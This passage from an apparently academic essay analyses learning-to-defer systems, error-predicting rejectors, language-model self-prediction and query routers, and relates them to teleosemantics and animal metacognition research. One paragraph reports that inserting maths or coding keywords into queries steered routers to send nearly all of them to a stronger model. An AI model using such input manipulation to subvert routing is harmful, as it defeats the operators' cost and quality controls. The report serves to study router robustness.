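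With real annotators from CIFAR-10H, the decoupled loss again had the highest system accuracy, while the accuracy of the classifier trained with the asymmetric softmax fell from 89% with five annotators to 47% with twenty. On Covertype, a tabular dataset about forest types, five pretrained models were the experts. The decoupled system reached 93.4% accuracy and its classifier 94.1%. If both figures cover the whole test set, deferring lowered accuracy slightly even here. Choosing the best expert for each input would have been 9.8 points more accurate than always using the best single expert, so the difficulty was in predicting which expert to trust on each input. One likely reason is that the system compares the classifier's confidence with the largest of several estimates, which is often too high.

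Stable training also doesn't make the classifier complement the expert. The decoupled loss trains the class scores with ordinary cross-entropy, so the limited classifier from the start of this section would defer both A and C, as it does with the softmax loss. The loss of Mozannar and colleagues lets the classifier specialise, but its outputs are not separate estimates of the two accuracies.

### Reading a score short of the optimum

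If a loss has a separate logistic term for each expert, a limited model's score still has a definite meaning. For inputs the model cannot tell apart, the best score is the expert's average accuracy on them. Suppose the model's output for the expert cannot distinguish type A, where the expert's accuracy is 0.90, from type D, where it is 0.55. The output settles halfway between them at 0.725, which is correct for the two types together but wrong for each. If the class outputs do distinguish the types, the system defers type D because 0.725 is above the classifier's accuracy there, 0.70. The system's error on type D then rises from 0.30 to 0.45.

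Incomplete training adds a further, bounded error. If an expert's logistic term is within 0.02 of its minimum on average, the root-mean-square error in the estimated accuracy is at most 0.10. The training curve does not show how far the term is from its minimum, because the minimum depends on the unknown accuracies.

Scores from a shared softmax can't be interpreted this directly. A low deferral score may mean that the expert is weak, that other experts are also good, or, with the winner-take-all loss, that another expert scored higher early in training. The scores may still rank inputs usefully, as SelectiveNet's head did beyond its target coverage, but one has to check this on new data.

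New data are essential because a large network can fit its training labels almost perfectly. When Mozannar and Sontag trained a mixture loss on CIFAR-10 with an expert who was perfect on some classes, the classifier's training loss fell towards zero while the expert's stayed the same, so the system learned never to defer. This was nearly the right decision on the training images, which the classifier almost never got wrong, but it gave little information about the classifier's errors on new images.

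## How can we test whether a rejector tracks its classifier?

At its optimum, a post-hoc rejector defers input types B and C and leaves A and D to the classifier. It may defer B and C because this classifier does worse than the expert on them, or because it has learned that they are the types to defer. On inputs like those in training, the rejector would defer the same cases either way, so more such test data can't distinguish the two explanations. To tell them apart, one has to change the classifier, the inputs or the expert while keeping the other two fixed.

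### Three changes and what they predict

Suppose engineers repair the classifier on type C, cutting its error there from 95% to 5%. The expert errs on 20% of type C cases, so the system should now answer those cases itself.

Or suppose a new scanner makes type A images look like type C images to the rejector, but the classifier still errs on only 5% of them. The system should keep answering them.

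Finally, suppose the expert tires and their accuracy on type B falls from 80% to 50%. The classifier is right on 60% of type B, so the system should stop deferring type B to the expert.

| Change | Score follows the kind of input | Score follows the classifier's error | Score follows the classifier's error relative to the expert's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier repaired on C | C stays high | C falls | C falls |
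| A looks like C, same classifier error | A rises | no change | no change |
| Expert tires on B | no change | no change | B falls |

For example, the log error ratio would fall from 1.56 to −1.39 on type C after the repair, and from 0.69 to −0.22 on type B once the expert tires.

A frozen rejector that sees only x can't respond to the repair. Soen and colleagues define the best post-hoc rejector as a function of x for one fixed classifier, and the classifier has no influence on the rejector once training ends. After the repair, type C still gets a score of 1.56 and the system still defers it. The average loss stays at 0.1875 until someone retrains the rejector, which lowers the loss to 0.15.

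An update that makes the classifier worse does more harm. If the classifier's error on type A rose to 0.95, the frozen rejector would still send type A inputs to it, and the loss would rise to 0.4125, compared with 0.20 if the rejector were retrained.

This kind of frozen rejector therefore behaves as the "kind of input" column predicts, even if its training loss counted only actual mistakes. The classifier influences the rejector only during training. Language-model services face this problem whenever a new model comes out. *LLMRank* (2025), which proposes a query router built on explicit features of the prompt, notes that existing routers often need complete retraining when new models arrive.

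### Access to the classifier's outputs

Softmax response has no such delay, because the system recomputes it from the current classifier on every input. If the faulty classifier assigned probability 0.55 to the wrong label for type C and the repaired one assigns 0.95 to the right label, confidence rises immediately.

But if the faulty classifier put 0.95 on the wrong label, softmax response is 0.95 both before and after the repair. A system that answers whenever this confidence exceeds the expert's accuracy would answer type C both times, with a loss of 0.375 before the repair and 0.15 after. The frozen rejector's loss is 0.1875 both times, so it does better before the repair and worse after. Neither system changes its decision on type C, although the repair changes which decision is right.

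A rejector can also take as input the classifier's activations, the numbers that the classifier's internal layers compute. These change when the classifier changes, but the rejector was trained only on the old activations, so its score may change in the wrong direction. A good test compares the change in the score with the measured change in the classifier's error.

The reverse test changes the classifier's outputs without changing its errors. Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) point out in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* that softmax response depends on the scale of the raw class scores. Multiplying all the scores by the same positive number never changes a label, but with more than two classes it can change which inputs have the highest softmax response. Suppose there are three classes, and the top score exceeds the other two by 1 and 7 on one input and by 1.5 and 1.5 on another.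 Softmax response is 0.73 on the first input and 0.69 on the second. Doubling all the scores changes these values to 0.88 and 0.91, which reverses their order even though the classifier makes exactly the same mistakes.

The gap between the two highest raw scores passes this test. The gaps are 1 and 1.5 before the doubling and 2 and 3 after it. Liang and colleagues proposed two confidence scores based on such margins and found them more reliable than softmax-based scores across a range of datasets and classifiers.

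### New inputs for an old classifier

Liang and colleagues also changed the inputs while keeping pretrained classifiers fixed. They mixed ordinary test inputs with two other kinds. Some came from classes the classifier doesn't know, so it always gets them wrong. Others came from known classes but a different distribution, and it gets some of these right. A score that follows the classifier's errors should rank inputs from all three groups together by their risk of being misclassified.

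A detector of unusual inputs instead tracks whether an input is familiar. Even a perfect detector would reject unfamiliar images that the classifier labels correctly and accept familiar images that the classifier gets wrong. In the four-type example, such a detector would accept type C because it is as common as the other types. Liang and colleagues therefore argue for judging a score by the errors left among the accepted inputs rather than by how well it separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

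Inputs unlike any of types A to D are a harder test for a rejector trained on x alone than a change in how common those types are. Changing the frequencies leaves the best decisions the same, but the rejector's training gives it no evidence about the classifier's errors on the new inputs. Scores computed from the classifier's outputs are still available for these inputs, though the classifier may be confidently wrong.

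### An expert who tires

In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) varied the expert's accuracy over sequences of 50 CIFAR-10 images. They based the simulated experts on three real annotators, whose accuracy rose and fell during a session. A simulated expert's chance of being right depended only on an image's position in the sequence, not on the image itself.

The experiment compared three kinds of rejector, all trained with versions of Mozannar and Sontag's loss. The first had no information about time. The second had a separate deferral score for each of the 50 steps. The third used a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, and also received the expert's most recent observed result. The table gives system accuracy in percent.

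| Rejector | Annotator 454 | Annotator 1004 | Annotator 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information about time | 90.4 | 91.5 | 93.9 |
| Separate score for each step | 93.8 | 93.5 | 94.9 |
| Recurrent, with feedback | 93.7 | 93.7 | 94.8 |
| Recurrent, without feedback | 93.3 | 93.6 | 94.8 |

The time-blind rejector applied the same rule throughout, as expected, since its score can represent only the expert's average accuracy. The other two kept more images for the classifier when the expert was doing badly. When Mou and colleagues replayed the annotators' real answers, the recurrent rejector's gains were similar, at 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points. With 200 answers per annotator, the smallest gain could be due to chance.

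Feedback made little difference in the main experiment, so the original ambiguity returns, this time about whether the rejector tracks the expert's current accuracy or the time in the session. The two can't be told apart if accuracy follows the same curve in every session. Mou and colleagues separated them by adding a temporary drop in accuracy that had not occurred in training. When annotator 454's accuracy dropped by 0.15, feedback added 0.58 points. The recurrent rejector therefore does respond to the expert's current state, but most of its advantage comes from having learned how accuracy usually changes over a session.

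The adaptive rejectors also did better on chest X-rays, with a simulated radiologist who tired over each working day. AUROC rose from 0.792 to about 0.837. AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

A deployed system gets the expert's results only on the cases it defers. Mou and colleagues note that a system that rarely defers can't detect when the expert recovers. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) includes this limit in its problem setup, where a system keeps learning as cases arrive, while experts come and go and their reliability changes. After each case, the system's only feedback is whether the option it chose was right and what that option cost.

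A system that always deferred type C inputs would never get evidence that it could now label them correctly itself. Dang and colleagues' algorithm therefore sometimes picks an option at random. With two classes, one expert and an exploration rate of 0.1, it would try each of the two options it would not otherwise pick on about 3% of inputs.

They prove that, under assumptions about the surrogate and the model family, the total excess loss over T cases grows no faster than T^(2/3). The guaranteed average excess per case shrinks as T^(−1/3), so cutting it to a tenth takes a thousand times as many cases. Under a further condition on the scores, a hundred times as many is enough once T is large enough. The excess is measured against the best single linear rule, which can follow a drifting expert only if the input includes something that reveals the drift, such as the time.

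### Does a language model predict its own mistakes best?

None of these experiments replaces the classifier while keeping everything else the same. Work on large language models comes closer, because researchers can record which answers one model gets right and wrong, then train different models on that record.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) trained language models to estimate from a question alone whether they would answer it correctly. Such a predictor might recognise questions that are hard for most models, or it might use information that only the model itself has. If it uses the model's own information, a predictor built on that model should be more accurate than one built on another model and trained on the same record of the first model's right and wrong answers.

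Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, ran this comparison on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. Without seeing the answer, Llama3-70B predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama3-70B's success with 78.2% accuracy. This near-tie is weak evidence because Llama3-70B answers about 78% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would be about as accurate.

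Their other results are more informative. They trained Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, on the records of eight models together. It predicted each model's success better than a copy trained only on that model's record, by 2.2 percentage points on average. It had about eight times as much training data as each copy, but all the extra data came from other models' records, so those records seem to help predict a given model's success. Part of the gain remained when the predictor was given only the question, which suggests that the models tend to fail on the same questions. For Phi-3-mini, whose record was not in its training data, it reached an AUROC of 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own record.

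In most of these tests, the predictor also read the model's answer, and much of its skill came from judging whether that answer was right. Such a predictor could respond to a repair of type C without retraining or any information about how the classifier works, because its input would include the new answer. When Xiao and colleagues removed the answering model's name from a version of the predictor that saw only the question and the chosen option, its AUROC fell only from 0.852 to 0.847.

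In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) found a small exception. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to predict from a question whether a given model would answer it correctly. Some probes used that model's own activations and others used a different model's. On the full test sets, the model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. But any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and about 75% of mathematical ones, so a probe on another model's activations could do well by predicting that other model's success.

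Ashuach and colleagues then tested the same probes only on questions where exactly one of the two models was right. The model's own activations now did better on factual questions in all nine combinations of model and dataset, closing about 5% of the remaining gap to a perfect AUROC, but they had no advantage on mathematics. The factual advantage was near zero in the early layers and grew with depth, as would be expected if it came from the model retrieving a stored fact.

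The size of the factual advantage is hard to interpret because selecting questions where the two models disagree handicaps a probe that has learned to predict the other model's success. Still, this handicap exists only if activations contain information specific to the model that produced them. The results are consistent with a large component shared by both models and a small one specific to each.

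### Changing the questions or the amount of reasoning

A predictor that relies on the kind of question should fail when tested on different kinds. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) tested this with a text encoder of only 22.7 million parameters, too small to store many of the facts in question. On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, a predictor using this encoder reached an AUROC of 0.826 at predicting whether LLaMA-3-8B would answer correctly, and one using LLaMA's own activations reached 0.888. When the training and test questions came from different subject areas, these scores fell to 0.576 and 0.703. Most of the encoder's original performance had come from identifying subjects LLaMA was good at, but LLaMA's activations remained more predictive on new subjects.

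Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) saw a similar pattern in *No Answer Needed*. They trained probes on trivia questions, using activations recorded before the model began its answer. On other trivia questions, a predictor based on an unrelated text-embedding model did slightly better than the probes. The probes' AUROC was 0.10 to 0.22 higher than the best alternative's on questions about people's birth years, and 0.05 to 0.18 higher on questions about cities. Every method failed on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The comparison doesn't include probes on another language model's activations, so some of the probes' advantage may come from richer features rather than private information.

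The closest test to repairing the classifier is to run the same model on the same questions with more reasoning. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, ran GPT-OSS-20B at three levels of reasoning on competition mathematics problems that also had difficulty ratings based on students' results. As reasoning increased, the correlation between the difficulty that probes predicted for the model and the difficulty for students fell from about 0.65 to 0.45. At every level, the probes predicted the model's failures better than the student-based ratings did. The probes therefore had not simply learned how difficult the problems were for humans.

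However, Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a new probe for each level, so the result doesn't show that a frozen probe would have followed the change. The probes also became less accurate. Their rank correlation with the model's success rate was 0.58 at the lowest level and 0.40 at the highest, while the correlation for a predictor based on word frequencies fell from 0.42 to 0.25. On a wider set of mathematics problems, the model's accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0% while the probes' AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64, so a better classifier can evidently be harder to predict.

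Comparing two answers to the same question controls for the question's difficulty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) makes this comparison in a language model that passes its input through the same layers repeatedly. Its probes predict whether an answer will succeed from activations on the prompt and the first few words of the response. Across different questions, they did about as well as a predictor that used features of the question. But between two attempts at one question, the activations still carried information about which would succeed. A predictor that uses only the question can't distinguish the attempts, because it gives both the same score.

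### What query routers rely on

Query routers, a commercial application of deferral, choose which of several language models should answer a query, usually from its text alone. In *The Routing Plateau* (2026), Lu, Zhang and colleagues compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. The five best methods differed by only 0.22 percentage points on average. One of them looks up similar past queries and picks the model that did best on them.

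Even the best configurations were 10.6 to 29.4 points below an oracle that picks a correct model whenever there is one. Part of such a gap could be luck that no router can predict. For example, if the classifier's and the expert's errors on type D were independent, at least one of them would be right 86.5% of the time, but the best possible rejector reaches only 70%. Lu and colleagues tested this on one benchmark by sampling each model ten times and using the majority result. About 93% of the gap remained, so random variation between a model's answers explains little of it.

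They attribute the gap to routers learning which models are strong overall rather than which will succeed on a particular query. On the same benchmark, the 14% of queries that few models answered correctly accounted for 65% of the gap. The routers kept choosing the generally strong models for these queries, although the correct answers were spread more evenly across models. Using about 13 times as much training data, larger text encoders and further fine-tuning together raised accuracy by only 1.24 points on average.

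These routers mostly use surface features of the text. *Routing Without Embeddings* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the neural text encoder with 128 regular expressions that match features such as punctuation, capital letters and formal notation. Average accuracy over four benchmarks was 76.43%, compared with 76.41% for the best neural encoder and 73.50% for always using the best single model. A router can thus gain about three points over a fixed choice just by mapping surface features to past results.

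Small changes to the input can cause such a map to give the wrong decision. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025) describes adding mathematical or coding keywords to queries about other subjects that routers had been sending to a weaker model. The routers then sent an average of 98% of these queries to the stronger model. Keywords can make a query harder, but they are unlikely to have made nearly all of these queries too hard for the weaker model. This is the new-scanner test from the start of the section, and the routers behaved as if they tracked the kind of input rather than its difficulty for the weaker model.

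Commercial routers seem to have the same weakness. Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, tested six of them in 14 settings. None beat choosing at random between two well-chosen models at the same average cost, and some were more than 10 percentage points worse. Most sent nearly all queries from a given source, such as a benchmark, to a single model. Within a source, their choices were almost unrelated to how many models failed on the query.

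A router should choose based on the difference between two models' chances of success, so that missing relation is not a fault in itself. In Wang and colleagues' formula, a model of ability θ answers a query of difficulty d correctly with probability 1 / (1 + exp(d − θ)). For abilities of 2 and 0, the stronger model's advantage is 46 percentage points at difficulty 1 but only 4 points at difficulty 5, where both usually fail. Even an ideal router could therefore show little overall relation between difficulty and the strength of the model it chooses. The failure to beat random choice is better evidence that commercial routers don't track their models' errors.

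Wang and colleagues also built a router that predicts a query's difficulty from a language model's activations and sends harder queries to the stronger of two models. Its choices followed difficulty within each source, but it was no more accurate than random routing at the same cost. The cheaper model was only 1.6 points less accurate overall, so there was little to gain from choosing between them.

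## Is a map of a classifier's errors a representation of the classifier?

A post-hoc rejector is in effect a map of where one classifier goes wrong, at least compared with its expert. People who build such systems often describe them in terms of self-knowledge. Geifman and El-Yaniv want models that "know what they do not know", and Verma and Nalisnick write that the rejector "can be interpreted as a meta-classifier" that determines which inputs suit the classifier. The second description is easier to satisfy, because a meta-classifier might only sort inputs into two groups, while the first seems to require a model to have some representation of its own abilities.

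A representation's content is what it is about and what it conveys about that thing. In the running example, the post-hoc rejector defers types B and C, and there are at least three views of what its score represents. On the region view, the score represents only a set of inputs. On the history view, it represents the classifier's errors, because those errors explain why training put the boundary where it is. On the self-model view, even a map of the classifier's errors doesn't represent the classifier, because that would require modeling the classifier as a thing with properties.

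### Only a region of inputs

The mathematics supports the region view. The rejector is a function of x, so it receives an X-ray and no information about the classifier. Suppose a hospital bills types B and C at a different rate and trains a network to output +1 for them and −1 for A and D. A post-hoc rejector trained with the hinge loss has the same optimal outputs. The two networks could have identical weights, although training the billing network involved no classifier. If identical networks must represent the same thing, the rejector represents types B and C.

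But a representation must be capable of being wrong. If the region is just the set of inputs that get a positive score, the network can never misplace an input, so the region needs an independent definition, such as "types B and C". For the billing network, the training labels provide one. The rejector's training data contained no type labels, only images and a record of whether the classifier and the expert were right about each. Types B and C form a group in that record only because the classifier does worse on them than the expert does. Defining the region the rejector represents therefore requires referring to its training, and so to the classifier's errors.

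### Content from what training kept

The history view belongs to a family of theories called teleosemantics, which derive a representation's content from its function, and its function from a history of selection. Pain and Mann (2024), in *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, set out Ruth Millikan's version, in which a sender produces a representation and a receiver acts on it. Their function is to bring about the effect that evolution, learning or a designer selected them for. Gradient descent plausibly counts as selection of this kind.

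Here the sender is the network that computes r(x), and the receiver is the rule that defers when r(x) is positive. On Millikan's theory, a signal's content is roughly the condition that must hold for the receiver's response to serve its function. A positive score therefore means that the classifier is more likely than the expert to be wrong, since deferring lowers the expected loss only in that case. If rejecting instead incurs a fixed loss c, a positive score means that the classifier's probability of error is above c.

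In the 1980s Fred Dretske developed a related theory based on learning within an individual's lifetime. On his account, a state indicates a condition if the two reliably occur together. It represents the condition if learning gave it control over behaviour because it indicates that condition. Post-hoc training fits this description well, because the classifier's recorded mistakes raise the score. If the record had shown few mistakes on type C, with the same images and expert answers, type C would have received a negative score. Changing the record in this way would not affect the billing network.

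On the history view, however, the defer output trained with Mozannar and Sontag's softmax loss represents only the expert's accuracy, because the classifier's mistakes are not used to train it.

Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) develops a theory of "subpersonal" representations, which belong to parts of a mind rather than to a whole person, so it naturally fits a component such as a rejector. Shea argues that representations get their content from the relations between internal states and the world that explain how a system performs its task. In a reply to critics, Shea emphasises that correct representation should help explain success and misrepresentation should help explain failure.

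The repaired classifier from the previous section can test what the rejector's score means. A frozen rejector keeps deferring type C after the repair, although the classifier should now answer. If the score means that the classifier is more likely than the expert to be wrong, it is now false, which explains the needless deferrals. If it means "type B or C", it is still true, and the failure needs another explanation. Shea's criterion favours reading the score as about errors.

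A drawback of the history view is that two networks with identical weights can represent different things. Suppose the hospital copies its billing network into the clinic and uses it to decide which X-rays go to the radiologist. From the first day, the copy makes the same decisions as the trained rejector, but training never shaped it to track anyone's errors. A defender can say that the network starts to represent those errors once the staff keep it because it reduces mistakes. Critics find it odd that its content would change when nothing inside the network does.

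### When several contents fit

The best-known objection to teleosemantics is the problem of indeterminate content, usually illustrated with a frog. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, which in its pond are usually flies, and flies are food. Evolution favoured frogs that snapped at things with all three properties, so it is unclear whether the frog's visual signal means "fly", "food" or "small, dark, moving thing".

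It is similarly unclear what a rejector's score represents. During training, four descriptions fit a high score on an image of type C equally well: the image is of type C, the classifier is usually wrong on such images, the classifier is wrong on them more often than the expert, and deferring lowers the loss. Changing the training record separates some of these descriptions, but a critic can point out that the network could only detect the errors by detecting features of type C. An explanation of the high score should therefore include both the classifier's errors and the features the network uses to detect them.

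Teleosemantic theories disagree about how to decide what a signal represents. Millikan looks at what the receiver needs. A frog needs food, and a deferral rule needs the expert to be the better choice. Karen Neander looked at what the sender responds to. On her approach, the frog represents something small, dark and moving, and the rejector represents a kind of image.

Dretske thought that very simple systems might have no determinate content of this sort, but that learning could provide it. If an animal can recognise a danger by its smell, sound or shape, and can learn new signs of it, no fixed list of signs explains its behaviour. All the signs indicate the same danger. A rejector trained once on one kind of scan is like the simple system. If engineers instead retrain it after each change of scanner or classifier, and it defers a different set of images each time, only the comparison of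 errors stays constant throughout. This gives a better reason to treat that comparison as the content.

### Animals that decline hard trials

Psychologists have argued over the same question about animals since the 1990s. When an animal declines a difficult trial, it may be monitoring its own uncertainty, or it may have learned to give a third response to certain stimuli.

Hampton (2009), in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, defines metacognition broadly, as monitoring and controlling one's own cognitive processes. A demonstration needs a main behaviour that can be scored, some variation in how well the animal does it, a second behaviour such as declining, and a correlation between the second behaviour and performance on the first. By analogy, a classifier with a competent rejector meets all four conditions. But Hampton stresses that meeting them doesn't settle whether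 the mechanism is private, using information that only the subject has, or public, using information available to anyone, such as how hard the question looks. For example, a friend can probably predict as well as you can whether you could answer a six-year-old's question about your own field. This is the reasoning behind the tests in which one language model tried to predict another's mistakes.

In the first animal experiment, published in 1995, a dolphin pressed one paddle for a tone of 2,100 Hz and another for any lower tone. A third paddle replaced the trial with an easy one. The dolphin pressed it mostly for tones just below 2,100 Hz, where it made the most mistakes. However, the hard trials fell in one range of frequencies, so the dolphin could have learned to press the third paddle for that range. Hampton suggests moving the whole task to higher tones. An animal that monitors its uncertainty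 should immediately decline the new difficult trials, while one that learned a range would have to learn a new one.

In later experiments, apes and monkeys could look into opaque tubes before choosing the one with food, and most looked more often when they hadn't seen where the food went. Monkeys declined memory tests more often for shapes in the middle of a list, which they remembered less well. In another study, they bet tokens on their answers before learning whether they were right. The table gives Hampton's assessment of three explanations that don't require introspection.

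| Experiment | Learned cues in the test | Cues from the animal's own hesitation | Declining because no other response is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin, tones | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Apes and monkeys, tubes | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible |
| Monkeys, lists of shapes | Ruled out | Possible | Possible |
| Monkeys, bets after answering | Ruled out | Possible | Ruled out |
| Monkeys, choice before a memory test | Ruled out | Unlikely | Ruled out |

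Each explanation has a rough counterpart in machine learning. A rejector whose only input is x relies on cues in the test. Softmax response is more like noticing one's own hesitation, since it measures how strongly the classifier favours its answer. A network that scores deferring alongside the classes resembles the third explanation. If the deferral score were the same for every input, the system would defer whenever no class had a high score.

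The experiment in the last row, which Hampton published in 2001, comes closest to excluding all three. A monkey saw an image and, after a delay, chose whether to take a memory test on it. A correct answer earned a favoured food, while declining guaranteed a less attractive one. The monkeys were more accurate on tests they chose than on tests they had to take. They overwhelmingly declined the test on trials with no image, and declined more often after long delays. In 2009, Hampton tentatively considered introspection the most likely explanation. Hampton (2019) wrote that some metacognition in monkeys appears to be based on introspection of private mental states.

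Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, describe an even more direct test. Researchers disrupted a monkey's memory with magnetic brain stimulation, and the monkey still declined appropriately. This resembles damaging a classifier without changing its inputs and finding that the rejector responds. A rejector that takes only x as input would fail such a test.

### Two explanations with the same curve

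Some researchers tried to settle the debate with mathematical models. In one experiment, monkeys still avoided difficult trials when they got feedback only after a block of trials, which made it hard to connect a reward with a particular stimulus. Le Pelley (2012), in *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals?*, argued that simple reinforcement learning explains this behaviour too.

Smith, Zakrzewski and Church (2015), in *Formal models in animal-metacognition research*, reply that a good fit cannot show which process the animal uses. In their example, a macaque judged whether a box of dots was sparse or dense, across 60 levels of density. It could also make a third response, which skipped to the next trial without reward or feedback. Over about 3,000 trials, the macaque used this response most near the middle of the density scale.

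Smith and colleagues fitted two models to this pattern. In the "associative" model, errors weaken the sparse and dense responses near the middle, skipping has a constant strength, and the animal makes whichever response is strongest. In the "metacognitive" model, the animal skips whenever its impression of the density falls between two cut-offs, which fitted best at 27.1 and 34.2. The associative model's predictions differed from the macaque's response rates by 0.019 on average, and the metacognitive model's by 0.014. When they fitted the metacognitive model to the associative model's predictions, the average difference was only 0.0013.

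The names of the associative and metacognitive models could almost be swapped. The associative model has the form of Chow's rule, because it compares a constant with a quantity that falls as errors become more common, while the metacognitive model marks out a region of inputs. Similarly, "defer when the classifier's error exceeds the expert's" and "defer these images" can describe the same rejector behaviour equally well.

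Smith and colleagues reject preferring the associative explanation by default, though they don't conclude that monkeys are metacognitive. Humans produce nearly the same curves in some of these tasks and say they felt uncertain, so the researchers consider it simpler to explain both species the same way. They also argue that one general ability to monitor uncertainty is simpler than a new learned cue for each task. That argument is weaker for a rejector, since its training procedure is known and doesn't require such an ability.

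Capuchin monkeys provide some evidence that declining to answer is more than choosing a third category. Subias and colleagues report that capuchins readily learned to classify boxes of dots as sparse, intermediate or dense. But when the third option was to skip the trial, they rarely used it, even when mistakes were penalized. If skipping were just a label for middling stimuli, they should have learned it about as easily. However, capuchins are also willing to take risks, and they skipped more often after researchers changed the rewards.

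Peter Carruthers has a different objection, though he agrees that conditioning alone cannot explain the experiments. Subias and colleagues describe a proposal by Carruthers and Williams in which the animal judges a choice to be risky, or feels anxious, and reacts to that. The animal can be uncertain and react this way without representing the fact that it doesn't know the answer.

This distinction applies to softmax response. A classifier that splits its probability between two labels is uncertain about the image, and a threshold on the top probability reacts to that uncertainty. Neither the classifier nor the threshold has to represent the classifier as uncertain. A post-hoc rejector differs in this respect because its training compared the classifier's answers with the true labels.

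### Representations about representations

Under the test in Shea (2014), *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational*, one representation is about another in the relevant sense only if the correctness of the first depends on the content of the second. A note that the diagnosis in a radiologist's report is wrong passes this test, but a note that the report is in blue ink fails even though it is about a representation, because its correctness doesn't depend on what the report says.

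Shea applies the test to the activity of some dopamine neurons, which fire more when an animal gets an unexpected reward and less when an expected reward fails to arrive. Their activity follows the difference between the reward received and the reward predicted. Shea argues that this signal has two kinds of content. It indicates that the prediction differs from the current reward, and by how much, and it instructs the brain to revise the prediction accordingly.

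The signal is better read as "more juice than predicted" than as "more juice than usual", which would be only about the world. Suppose a monkey usually gets two drops of juice but mistakenly expects one. When two drops arrive, the neurons fire more, even though two drops is the usual amount. Only "more than predicted" fits this case and explains why raising the prediction is the right response.

Type C images play the same role for the post-hoc rejector. A high score on them could mean "the classifier is more likely than the expert to be wrong", which is true and explains why deferring works. It could not correctly mean "this image is ambiguous", a claim only about the data, because one label has a probability of 0.95. Whether the classifier is wrong depends on what its label means, so a score with the first meaning passes Shea's test. If the region view is right, the score does not have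 that meaning and fails the test.

This test may be easy to pass. When a classifier learns by gradient descent on cross-entropy, the training signal for the true class is its predicted probability minus 1, and the signal for any other class is its predicted probability. If the classifier gives the true label a probability of 0.05, the signal is −0.95, meaning the prediction was 0.95 too low, and training then raises it. By Shea's reasoning, this signal too could be a representation about a representation, and almost every neural network has had such signals during training. Pain and Mann likewise hold that prediction errors represent the mismatch between a prediction and what it predicts, and they apply this throughout a theory of perception and action. One can accept that such representations are common, since Shea's argument doesn't require the system to have any concept of a prediction.

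The dopamine signal is also more closely connected than the rejector to what it represents, because the brain computes it from the current prediction. If learning moves the prediction a tenth of the way towards each reward, the monkey's prediction rises from 1 to 1.1 drops, and the next two-drop reward produces a signal of 0.9 instead of 1. A frozen rejector has no such link to the current classifier. Its score also doesn't lead the classifier to revise its label, since the system only changes who answers.

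### What a self-model would add

The self-model view also requires that the system represent the classifier as a thing with properties, that this representation change when the classifier does, and that the system be able to use it for more than one purpose.

A score r(x) does poorly on the first condition because it is a single number, without separate parts for the classifier and for what is said about it. The sentence "This classifier is often wrong on type C" has both parts, so replacing "this classifier" with the name of another classifier makes the sentence describe that one instead. Wang and colleagues' routing formula comes closer, because changing one model's ability value changes the formula's predictions for that model on every query.

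A frozen rejector that takes only x as input can't meet the second condition, and a rejector with access to the classifier's outputs might not meet it either.

How well a score meets the third condition depends on the loss. Suppose the mix of inputs changes so that type A makes up half of them and the other types a sixth each. With a score equal to the classifier's conditional risk, engineers could predict that the classifier's overall error will fall from 0.425 to 0.30. They could not calculate this from the hinge loss's score or the log error ratio alone. In practice, the system around a rejector usually uses the score only to decide who answers.

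These conditions may be too strict as a general test for metacognition. Subias and colleagues distinguish declarative metacognition, in which a subject attributes mental states to itself, from procedural metacognition, which consists of feelings such as confidence or doubt. The self-model view requires something close to the declarative kind, and even the monkeys in Hampton's memory experiment might not meet that standard. Subias and colleagues also note that people may rely on external cues when they judge their own knowledge, so using such cues doesn't rule out metacognition.

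Verma and Nalisnick's term "meta-classifier" is therefore easy to justify. It requires only the history view for a rejector trained on the classifier's mistakes, and hardly more than the region view if it means something that sorts inputs. "Know what they do not know" is at best true in a procedural sense. The system behaves differently where it is likely to be wrong, but nothing in it represents the classifier as lacking the answer.

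### What theories of consciousness ask for

According to some theories, consciousness depends on a system monitoring its own representations. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) use several scientific theories of consciousness to derive "indicator properties" to look for in AI systems. They assume for this purpose that carrying out the right computations is enough for consciousness.

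The brain's perceptual activity can come from the outside world, imagination or random noise. According to perceptual reality monitoring, one of the theories, a person consciously perceives something when a monitoring process marks this activity as a reliable reflection of the world. The corresponding indicator is metacognitive monitoring that distinguishes reliable perceptual representations from noise.

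A rejector meets this only in part. It estimates whether to rely on another component's output, but if its only input is x, it evaluates the image rather than the classifier's representation of it. A rejector that takes the classifier's activations as input comes closer, but it still estimates whether to defer, not whether the representation is reliable. In type B cases, the network may represent the X-ray well, and the label is doubtful only because the X-ray doesn't settle the diagnosis. The rejector is right to defer such a case, even though a monitor of perceptual reliability should accept the representation.

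Butlin and colleagues derive three other indicators from theories of this kind. The first is generative, top-down or noisy perception, which gives the monitor something to sort out. An ordinary image classifier has little of this, because it passes information only from image to label. The second is a general system for forming beliefs and choosing actions, with a strong tendency to update its beliefs according to the monitor. A rejector has no such influence, since the classifier's label stays the same whether or not the system defers. The third is a sparse and smooth code, in which similar perceptions have similar representations. The classifier might have such a code, but adding a rejector doesn't affect whether it does.

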